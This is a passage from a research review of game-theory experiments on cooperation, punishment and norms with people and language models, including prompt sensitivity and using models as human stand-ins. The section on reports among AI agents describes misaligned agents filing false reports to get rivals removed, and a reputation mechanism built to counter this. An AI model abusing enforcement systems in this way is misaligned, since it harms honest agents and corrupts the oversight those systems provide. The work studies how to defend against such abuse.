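Coordination games can also expose weaknesses that the Prisoner's Dilemma misses, such as GPT-4's failure to take turns.

Results from newer models also suggest that a model's cooperation rate gives little indication of how well it coordinates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play 38 games against one another and against fixed programs. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but their coordination rates all fell between 62% and 85%. These coordination rates are averages over several games, so they don't show whether a model has learned to take turns. The study also included no human players, and it is still unknown whether a person and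 a current model would settle into taking turns in Battle of the Sexes.

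## Experiments on punishment and norms in pairs and groups

Defection is ambiguous as a punishment, so experimenters studying enforcement extend the matrix game. They may let players give up points to reduce someone else's score, add a third party who can punish, or use a group, where players can leave the punishing to others.

### A public goods game with four players

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of a private sum to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a standard version in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. The multiplier is 1.6, so each token put into the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The table shows what one player earns by giving everything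 or nothing.

| | Player gives 20 | Player gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Other three give 20 each** | 32 | 44 |
| **Other three give 0** | 8 | 20 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and greed and fear are both 12 tokens. Each token given costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 0.6. Players can also give any amount in between, so researchers report average contributions instead of a cooperation rate.

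Reciprocity works less well in a group than in a pair. A player who stops contributing in response to one free rider lowers the free rider's payoff by 8 tokens, but also lowers the payoffs of the two other contributors by 8 each. A punishment stage solves this problem by letting each player assign punishment points to any other player they choose, after seeing what everyone gave. In Teo's version, each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target.

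Suppose three players give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The contributors each have 24 tokens and the free rider has 44, which is 12 more than they would have earned by contributing. Four punishment points would cancel this gain, and five would leave the free rider with 29, 3 fewer than if they had contributed. If one contributor pays for all five points, that player ends the round with 19 tokens and the other two keep 24. If the free rider then contributes in the next round, each of the others gains 8 tokens. This covers the punisher's cost, but the two who paid nothing do better.

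*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. Everyone benefits from enforcement but would prefer that somebody else paid for it. Splitting the cost would be fair, but the players must choose their points without first agreeing on a split. In the last round, a player who cares only about tokens would pay nothing.

People do pay to punish others in these experiments. The standard reference, Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), found that contributions rise when punishment is available. Teo draws on that paper and a later one by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter to put people's average contribution in the final round at 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

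### Language models with a punishment stage

Teo had groups of language models play the same game. All were Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
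| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The models already gave between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens without punishment, so none could have matched the human increase of about 12 tokens. All of them could still have given more with punishment, but they all gave slightly less.

One possible reason is that the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished agents more when they contributed more. Some people also punish high contributors, which Teo describes as free riders retaliating against the players who punished them. The models showed no such pattern of retaliation. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. However, punishing high contributors more can't be the whole explanation, because contributions fell most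 in the 3-billion-parameter model, which punished high and low contributors about equally.

Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" deterred the models, by calling the same points "deductions", "fees" or simply "points". Contributions were below the no-punishment level in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and label, so the lack of benefit doesn't depend on one wording. Teo attributes the fall to the cost of the sanctions, but wording clearly mattered as well, because the 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens across labels even though the cost was the same.

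The evidence on retaliation is weaker. When Teo's software couldn't read a model's punishment decision, it recorded a zero. Teo argues that this matters little for the correlations, but random false zeros would tend to weaken them. The models tested are also small and old, so the results provide little evidence about current systems.

### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each group had its own pot. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 extra tokens on punishing or rewarding each other. A punishment point again cost 1 token and removed 3, while a reward cost 1 and gave the recipient 1. The agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could deliberately target the same agent from one round to the next.

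The researchers compared conventional language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006). Free riders are agents that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
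| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not reported |
| *Conventional models* | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
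| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model. The two types differed less clearly in their choice of group, since o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and GPT-4o-mini often didn't. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before.

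Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the models mostly rewarded, while people mostly punished. The ratio between rewards and punishments doesn't show how much the agents punished, but their payoffs allow a rough estimate. Rewards only move tokens between agents, whereas each punishment point destroys 4 tokens in total. With o3-mini at medium effort, agents should have earned an average of 46.6 tokens a round from their contributions, but they earned 41.5. The difference of 5.1 tokens implies about 1.3 punishment points per agent per round. The same calculation gives about 1.1 points for Llama, so the two models punished to a similar extent and differed mainly in how much they rewarded. Llama's contributions were near the maximum, while o3-mini's stayed at roughly half the endowment throughout.

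This experiment can't show whether sanctions raised contributions. Agents chose their own group, and those inclined to contribute may also have been inclined to choose sanctions. Teo's design is better for this question because the experimenter decided which groups had a punishment stage.

### People and bots as third parties

A third party who punishes has lost nothing to the offender, so neither self-protection nor personal revenge explains the decision. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) used a third-party punishment game to study how people treat bots in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. In their main experiment, they analysed the choices of 3,761 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

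The game has two stages. First, a Helper either splits some money equally with a Beneficiary, who has none, or keeps it all. A Punisher sees this and can give up a quarter of their own money to make a selfish Helper lose half of theirs. In the second stage, a new player, the Trustor, learns what either the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The experimenters triple the amount, and the recipient chooses how much to return. Only people can be Trustors, but a bot can take any other role.

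People shared with 86% of human Beneficiaries and 59% of bots. The next table shows how often people punished a Helper who refused to share, and how much trust punishing earned them. Trust gain is the share of their money that Trustors sent to someone who had punished, minus the share they sent to someone who hadn't.

| The offence | People who paid to punish it | Trust gain from punishing it |
|---|---|---|
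| A person refused to share with a person | 48% | 21 points |
| A person refused to share with a bot | 27% | 5 points |
| A bot refused to share with a person | 42% | 19 points |

The clear difference is in the second row, where people were much less willing to punish on behalf of a bot, and observers gave them little credit when they did. This fits the idea that people don't regard a machine as a real victim.

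When the bot was the offender, people punished it nearly as often as they punished a person. The 6-point gap was not significant (95% confidence interval about −2 to 13 points). Makovi and colleagues write in their discussion that people earn less trust by punishing bots, but their comparison of 19 and 21 points doesn't support this (p = 0.64).

In a separate survey of 299 people, participants mostly denied that bots want money but agreed that bots behave as if they do, which may help explain why people would pay to take money from a bot that has no use for it. Makovi and colleagues argue that people also treat bots well or badly to signal something to other people. That explanation fits this game, because Punishers knew that a Trustor might see their choice and send them money. Punishment therefore wasn't necessarily a sacrifice, and some people may have paid for it as an investment in their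 reputation.

The experiment also included bots that punished a selfish person. They gained 19 points of trust, about the same as the 21 points that human Punishers gained, so observers seem to accept a bot in this role. But the result doesn't show how people respond to being punished by a bot. The Helper makes only one choice, so the game can't show whether punishment improves later behaviour. The researchers also didn't compare how often people shared when the Punisher was a bot and when it was a person.

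### Bots in larger groups

Tit-for-tat can make cooperation profitable in a pair, but it loses most of its effect in a group. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran 64 groups of 16 people and added bots to most of the groups. Each person was linked to some of the others and made one choice per round, to cooperate or defect, that applied to all of these neighbours. Cooperating cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10. The game lasted 30 rounds, though the players didn't know this.

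Most conditions with bots had 16 of them, each linked to one person. Someone with 5.4 neighbours, the average at the start, saved about $0.27 a round by defecting. A tit-for-tat bot could respond by withholding only its own $0.10. Cooperation fell during the game with these bots much as it did without any, and bots that always cooperated didn't prevent the decline either.

Other bots always cooperated and offered people a chance to change their neighbours, which they could refuse. The table shows the average share of people who cooperated, with eight groups in each condition.

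| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| To make or break a link chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| To make a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| To break a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The random offers are the fairest comparison because they gave people just as many extra chances to change neighbours. Helping people leave defectors did significantly better than the random offers. Offering links to cooperators failed because it also gave defectors more people to exploit.

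The bots that offered to break links also worked when Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots. In a final experiment, a single bot with five links improved cooperation. It encouraged people to leave defectors and, once all of someone's neighbours were cooperating, introduced that person to another cooperator.

The timing and choice of links seem to matter more than the overall shape of the network. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged groups of 24 people in five networks, from separate cliques to random links, and found that the network had no significant effect on average contributions. Shirado and Christakis's bots changed links during the game in response to what people had just done.

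Shirado and Christakis describe breaking links with defectors as a form of ostracism. It punishes the defector, who loses $0.10 a round when a cooperator leaves. But the cooperator saves $0.05 a round, so this isn't norm enforcement in the strict sense, which requires the punisher to bear a cost. People who only wanted to stop losing money would accept the same offers.

### Reports and removal among AI agents

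Punishment can also protect rule-breakers who use it themselves. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulations: agents that advertise products on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and fishing companies that share a lake. The simulations had no human players and no payoff matrix. Each simulation had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and agents could report one another for breaking them.

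Half of the agents were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by further training models on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They prompted others to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also included hints or instructions to abuse the reports.

At first, any report removed its target from the game. The agents trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports in the advertising and chatbot simulations, where an agent benefits from removing any competitor. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents mostly reported real offenders, perhaps because overfishing by others hurt them too.

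The most reliable solution gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + ... + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that a check has confirmed, f is the number that a check has rejected, and k sets the penalty for false reports. Because the penalty grows with each false report, an agent can't keep a good reputation by mixing true and false ones. The table compares this rule, with k = 3, to a simpler one that counts confirmed and rejected reports equally.

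| The agent's record | Equal weights | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One false report | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two false reports | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Ten true and ten false reports | 0.52 | 0.07 |

When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once the score reaches 0.67, a small language model checks the target's recent behaviour and removes the target if it has broken a rule. A new agent's reputation is high enough for its report alone to trigger a check, but an agent that has made one false report needs other reports to back it up.

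Ye and Steinhardt tested five mechanisms in 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. The growing penalty ranked first or second at separating good agents from bad in 11 of them. A harsher rule that removed anyone who filed a false report did best in several cases with openly abusive agents. But with the chatbots trained on bad advice and code, it did worse than chance, because it also removed good agents that made mistakes.

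These results show which agents get removed, but not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. Agents also didn't have to give anything up front to report others, so the simulations don't test whether agents would make a sacrifice to enforce a rule.

### What others do and what others approve of

The word "norm" can mean what people usually do or what they think people should do, and experiments often don't separate the two. These can differ, as when most people think everyone should contribute but few do. Someone who contributes may be copying the majority or trying to meet a standard, and contributions alone aren't enough to tell which.

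Teo, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and Shirado and Christakis measured behaviour but did not ask the players what they considered right. Ye and Steinhardt's norms are written rules, which need not match common practice or anyone's opinion. Wang, Song and colleagues recorded beliefs about what other people do.

Makovi and colleagues measured both senses in a follow-up with 2,514 people. Participants guessed how many Helpers shared or how many Punishers punished, said whether those players should, and guessed how many others would agree. They expected more agreement about what players should do than about what players actually do. Participants who expected broader agreement that Helpers should share also showed a larger difference in trust between Helpers who shared and Helpers who didn't. A 10-point increase in expected agreement went with a 2.6-point larger trust gain from sharing, after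 allowing for beliefs about actual behaviour. For punishment, the figure was 1.1 points.

To test whether these beliefs affect trust, Makovi and colleagues told Trustors that most people thought Helpers should share. In one experiment, this message increased the trust gain from 44 to 55 points for bots that shared with people, but had no clear effect for people who shared with bots. In a second experiment, it increased the gain from 37 to 46 points for people who shared with bots, but had no clear effect for bots that shared with people. The analysis also left out participants who didn't believe the message. In the second experiment, it compared believers with an unfiltered control group, and believers may be more trusting to begin with. The evidence that announcing a norm increases trust is therefore suggestive at best.

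Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, asked language models similar questions. Twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds, with 10 tokens each per round and no costly punishment. After each round, agents privately reported what contribution they thought was typical and what they thought was socially acceptable. For the second question, agents gave their own view of the standard, whereas Makovi and colleagues also asked how many others shared it.

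Asking these questions raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. The researchers showed agents their earlier answers before the next decision, so the questions were partly an intervention. Asking the questions without showing agents their earlier answers would reveal how much of the increase came from the reminder.

The agents' answers became more alike over time, especially about what was typical, which is unsurprising because they had just seen what their group gave. Agents also tended to move their next contribution towards the amounts they had called acceptable and typical, by about 0.21 tokens for each token of difference from the acceptable amount and 0.17 for each token from the typical one. GPT-4o-mini, however, moved towards the amount it had called typical but hardly at all towards the acceptable one, and in a quarter of cases it gave no acceptable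 amount.

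## Simulations in which language models stand in for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Anwar and Georgalos needed 234 participants for four treatments, and testing another payoff table would have meant recruiting more. Simulations with language models are far cheaper. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) put twelve models through 9,115 runs of five kinds of experiment on a single consumer graphics card.

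If a language model could stand in for the person, researchers could try hundreds of payoff tables and AI partners before recruiting anyone. But for its games against another model or a fixed program to show how a person and a model would play, the stand-in must respond to its partner as a person would, not just cooperate about as often as people do.

### How the simulations work

Gao and Raffo (2026) used a fairly typical method in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. Their prompt describes a game with two choices, blue and yellow, and gives the payoffs as text, such as 3 points if both players choose blue. It also lists both players' choices and the model's points in earlier rounds. The model must answer with a single letter, B or Y, and the researchers repeat the prompt if it writes anything else. After each round, they add the result to the history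 and prompt the model again.

Many researchers label the choices with colours or letters so that the model doesn't recognise the game. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to recall textbook games instead of working from the payoffs. Models also often tried to beat the other player even when this hurt both, so the researchers told them that each player's prize depended only on their own points.

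Small details can make a simulation hard to compare with human data. For example, Affonso tells models that they are in "round 1 of 10". Many human experiments instead end after a random number of rounds, and people cooperate less when they know which round is last.

Researchers can also check that a model understands the game. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) did this in *Nicer than Humans* by asking the model about the rules, the order of past moves and the running totals. The 2024 preprint gives example questions, such as which action a player took in round 5. A model can answer all of these correctly and still play very differently from a person.

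### Play against random and classical opponents

Fontana and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest because the newest of their three models was Llama 3. The models played 100 rounds against opponents that defected randomly at various rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless its opponent always cooperated. The opponents didn't react to the models' moves, so defecting always scored higher, and these games can't show whether a model would build cooperation with a partner that responds.

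*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Games lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. However, the prompt identified the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the models could draw on decades of published advice about how to win one.

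The tournament involved no people. In a separate test, ten people played against a fixed strategy, a strategy that changed midway, and the best-performing model. They cooperated with the model 69% of the time, but none of them played against another person, so we can't tell whether the model's identity or its play affected how often they cooperated.

The comparison of people and models is also unreliable. According to the paper's introduction, the models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy, but in its results the models took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4. If the reported payoffs are points per round, some are impossible. A person who cooperates in 78.5% of rounds can average at most 3.43 points with these payoffs, but the paper reports 4.12.

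### A close match across 121 games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues provide the best evidence for using models as substitutes. They repeated, with language models, an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival played one-shot games with random partners. R was always 10 and P always 5, while S ranged from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15, giving 121 games. Each model played every game 20 times.

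The table compares the models with people and with the Nash equilibrium prediction. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared difference from the human cooperation rate in each game.

| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
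| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama predicted human choices considerably better than the equilibrium did, without being assigned a personality. But its error of 18 points is larger than most of the machine penalties found in experiments with people, so even this model would be too imprecise to detect them.

The correlation of 0.89 also partly reflects easy cases. Only 65 of the 121 games meet the four conditions for a social dilemma. In 21 of the others, S is at least as high as T, so a cooperator can never score less than the other player. Both people and Llama cooperated much more in these 21 games than in the rest. Their agreement on these games raises the overall correlation but is only weak evidence that they behave alike in dilemmas.

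When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They got the close match to human data by asking it to reason in steps, then using Qwen to discard answers with faulty logic and extract the choice from the rest. Llama was also the best of three models. A fair test would fix the model and method in advance and then predict new human data. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have preregistered Llama's predictions for 320 further games, but nobody has yet run these games with people, so the predictions that the paper's title refers to are still untested.

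### Why a matching average is not enough

All 121 of those games were one-shot. In repeated games, two populations can have the same average cooperation rate for entirely different reasons.

Suppose people cooperate 80% of the time after their partner cooperates and 20% after their partner defects, while a model cooperates 40% of the time after cooperation and 60% after defection. If half of the players in each population cooperated in the last round, the average cooperation rate in the next round will be (80 + 20)/2 = 50% for people and (40 + 60)/2 = 50% for copies of the model. Each population can therefore stay at 50% indefinitely when it plays among itself.

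| Partner | People cooperate | The model cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Another member of the same population | 50% | 50% |
| A program that always cooperates | 80% | 40% |
| A program that always defects | 20% | 60% |

A researcher who saw only the first row might conclude that the model was a good substitute for people. If they used it to choose between the two programs, they would pick the one that always defects.

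In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six language models the instructions from an earlier human experiment.

| Game | People | Six models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending, δ = 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Random ending, δ = 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| Random ending, δ = 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Fixed length of one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The match at δ = 0.75 is a coincidence. People cooperated more as δ rose, while the models hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.75. Only GPT-4o, at 36.6%, was close to the combined figure. Claude 3.5 cooperated 98.7% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 0.8%. The last two rows describe the same game, since δ = 0 means there is never a second round. People treated the two versions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing.

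In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people on both average and individual responses. In the original human experiment, about 600 people at a time played in a network, each making one choice per round that applied to all their neighbours. A player earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for any other outcome, so the game contained greed but no fear. The researchers ran nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) in the same game and kept a version of Llama 4, whose average was closest to the human data.

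As with people, the Llama agents' cooperation fell over the early rounds and then levelled off. The next table compares the agents with people in more detail. In a lattice everyone has the same number of neighbours, while in a mixed network some have many more than others. The figures in brackets are standard deviations (SD). The last two columns give the typical error in predicting how often a player cooperates, given how many neighbours have just cooperated and what the player did in the last round.

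| Network | People, mean (SD) | Llama 4, mean (SD) | Error after cooperating | Error after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) | 40 points | 24 points |
| Mixed, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) | 36 points | 18 points |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29% (21) | 24% (5) | 34 points | 5 points |
| Mixed, changing neighbours | 32% (21) | 36% (9) | 22 points | 11 points |

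The averages differ by only 4 to 9 points, but the errors after a cooperative move are 22 to 40 points. The Llama agents were also too alike, except in the mixed network with fixed neighbours. In two of the four settings, an imaginary population of identical players who randomly cooperated at the average human rate matched the spread of individual cooperation rates better than Llama did. Making 20% of the agents choose at random reduced some of the errors but didn't make the other agents respond like humans.

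Gao and Raffo tested whether five small open models respond to a change of partner as people do. In the human data, people cooperated in 56.1% of 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. No model reproduced this drop. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions, and Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi-mini cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%), the opposite of what people did. Its average over the two conditions was still close to the human average, at 39% compared with 42%, so comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

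This evidence is limited because each model seems to have played only one game per condition. The "changing partners" were also a single copy of the model with no memory, so the models didn't face quite the same situation as the people.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

Bin Tareaf had twelve models play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Five cooperated in essentially every round, one never cooperated, and none had a cooperation rate within the human range he used, 20% to 50%. That range is rather narrow, since Nay and Vorobeychik found human cooperation rates from 10% to 78% across versions of the repeated game. But even the wider range would include only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that cooperated 73% of the time.

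Changes that should not matter sometimes had a large effect. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions, Qwen3 14B's cooperation fell from 85% to about 27%. A researcher who used only that order would have reported that the model was human-like. Most format changes had no significant effect, but content changes often did. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points, although step-by-step reasoning had helped make Llama's choices more human-like in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study.

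The same model can therefore behave very differently from one study to the next. In Cera Palatsi and colleagues' one-shot games, Qwen2.5 7B stayed close to the Nash equilibrium, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. It cooperated in every round of the repeated games run by Bin Tareaf and by Gao and Raffo. Some of this difference may be a sensible response to repetition, but it is hard to know how much because the prompts also differed.

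### Screening designs and agents before human trials

Even a perfect match in these comparisons would not show that a model treats machine partners as people do, because the human players in the matched dilemmas were playing other people. A model that copied them exactly would show no machine penalty unless it also cooperated less, as many people do, when it learned that its partner was a machine.

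Anwar and Georgalos found that chat greatly increased people's cooperation, while GPT-5.2 was cooperative with or without it. If they had replaced each person with a second copy of GPT-5.2, both copies would probably have cooperated almost throughout, and the simulation would have missed the effect of chat. They also describe an earlier experiment in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates that hardly changed with δ or the reward for cooperation. Q-learning agents, by contrast, responded to both in the same direction as people. Language models' responses to punishment are also a poor guide to people's, since Teo's models, unlike people, didn't contribute more when punishment was available.

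Simulations are more useful for finding problems before a human trial. A researcher can check that the AI partner can follow the instructions, that its play doesn't depend on the order of the options, and that it responds sensibly to a defection. For instance, a few games against a program that defects only once were enough to show that GPT-4 was unforgiving. These findings are about the AI partner itself, so they don't depend on a model imitating a person.

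Simulations can also suggest which conditions are worth testing on people, if researchers treat the results as predictions. *General Social Agents* (2025) is a good example of this approach. It used AI agents whose mix of strategies had been fitted to human choices in existing number-choosing games. The agents played four new games before any people did, and their choices predicted the human ones well. Agents with arbitrary descriptions did no better than the baseline in at least two of the four. These weren't cooperation games, but researchers could use the same procedure for a Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt.

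Ranking AI partners by how well they do with simulated people is riskier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service-style tasks and found the simulated users more uniform, more cooperative and less likely to object when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate in similar tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. If two AI partners differ by less than that in a simulation, the researcher should probably test both with people. Even a large difference could be misleading if every simulated person is too forgiving, so it makes sense for the tests with people to include at least one partner that did badly in the simulation.

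## Evidence on whether results carry beyond the matrix

A matrix game experiment produces a list of choices between two options. Researchers usually want to draw broader conclusions from these choices, for example that people are willing to exploit machines or that a language model is cooperative. Such conclusions depend on two assumptions. The first is that the game measures what it is meant to measure, so that a model cooperates because of the incentives and not because of how the prompt is laid out. The second is that players who cooperate in the game also cooperate elsewhere. The second can fail even when the first holds, since a person who understands the payoffs and exploits a program for points may still let a self-driving car merge in traffic.

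### Games that models have read about

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a huge literature, and language models train on large amounts of published text. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that models in social experiments may simply repeat findings from their training data. It criticizes an experiment that used a coordination game, and quotes the counterargument that no option in that game was best in advance, so the models had no correct answer to remember. That counterargument doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a dominant choice and, when repeated, a famous strategy called tit-for-tat.

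A model's familiarity with the game is a bigger problem for claims about models than for claims about people. GPT-5.2 may have learned from textbooks to announce tit-for-tat before a supergame, but the people who heard the announcement still earned real money by responding to it. It is less certain that GPT-5.2 would reciprocate in a situation it didn't recognise as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gao and Raffo tried to prevent recognition by never naming the game or mentioning prison. This removes the obvious clues, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Measuring the effect of familiarity requires comparing results for the same payoffs with and without the name.

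*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts that come close to this. Both use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 over ten rounds. The first names the game and calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". The second leaves out the name and asks the model to choose between cooperating fairly with another person and exploiting them for personal gain. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, reports that models cooperated more with the second prompt, which has moral wording. But the prompts differ in the game's name, the words for the options and the mention of a person, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

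People also respond to how a game is worded. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) cites research in which people chose differently depending on whether the experimenter described a game as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour. In the paper's own experiments, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 responded to both the payoffs and the story. Some sensitivity to the story is reasonable, because players can use it to judge what to expect from each other.

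### When the layout of a prompt changes the result

A model whose choices depend on formatting is harder to defend. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims*, Ye, Cao and their coauthors gave models the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The largest effect of layout was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 77 points) but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 36 points) and DeepSeek V3.2 (1 point).

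GPT-5.2 also played a program that always cooperates. It earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. A player earns 3 points for cooperating with this program and 5 for defecting, so 2 points is the largest possible difference. GPT-5.2 must have cooperated in essentially every round with the paragraph and defected in essentially every round with the table.

Other changes mattered much less. Cooperation usually shifted by less than 10 points when the prompt displayed earlier moves differently. Researchers therefore have to test which details matter for each model.

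In an experiment with people, the same model could therefore be a generous or an exploitative partner depending on a formatting choice that the experimenter thought trivial. If the model gets the same prompt for every participant, the experimenter can still compare, say, people who know it is a machine with people who don't, but the result may apply only to that prompt.

The overall cooperation rate can also hide differences between models that would matter to a person. Affonso looked at the last round of games with a known length, when nobody can retaliate. Anthropic's most advanced models still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, while the newest Google models, which had cooperated until then, always defected. Both might look like good partners in a long game, but the Google models would be poor partners for someone who meets them only once.

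### Payoffs that are not stakes

People earn money from these games, but language models don't. Gao and Raffo didn't convert points into money, and they consider it an advantage of their method that language models need no incentive to play. But if nothing depends on the points, it is unclear whether a model treats them as payoffs.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether the size of the payoffs affects cooperation by multiplying all four by the same positive number. This changes the size of the expected gain from defecting but can't turn a gain into a loss. The thresholds for δ stay the same because they are ratios of payoff differences. A player who cares only about the payoffs should therefore play the same way at every scale.

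The models had to minimise their penalties in the game. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the cooperator received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games.

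| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Chance alone will produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to estimate its size. For every model, the shuffled labels rarely produced a gap as large as the real one (p ≤ 0.0025).

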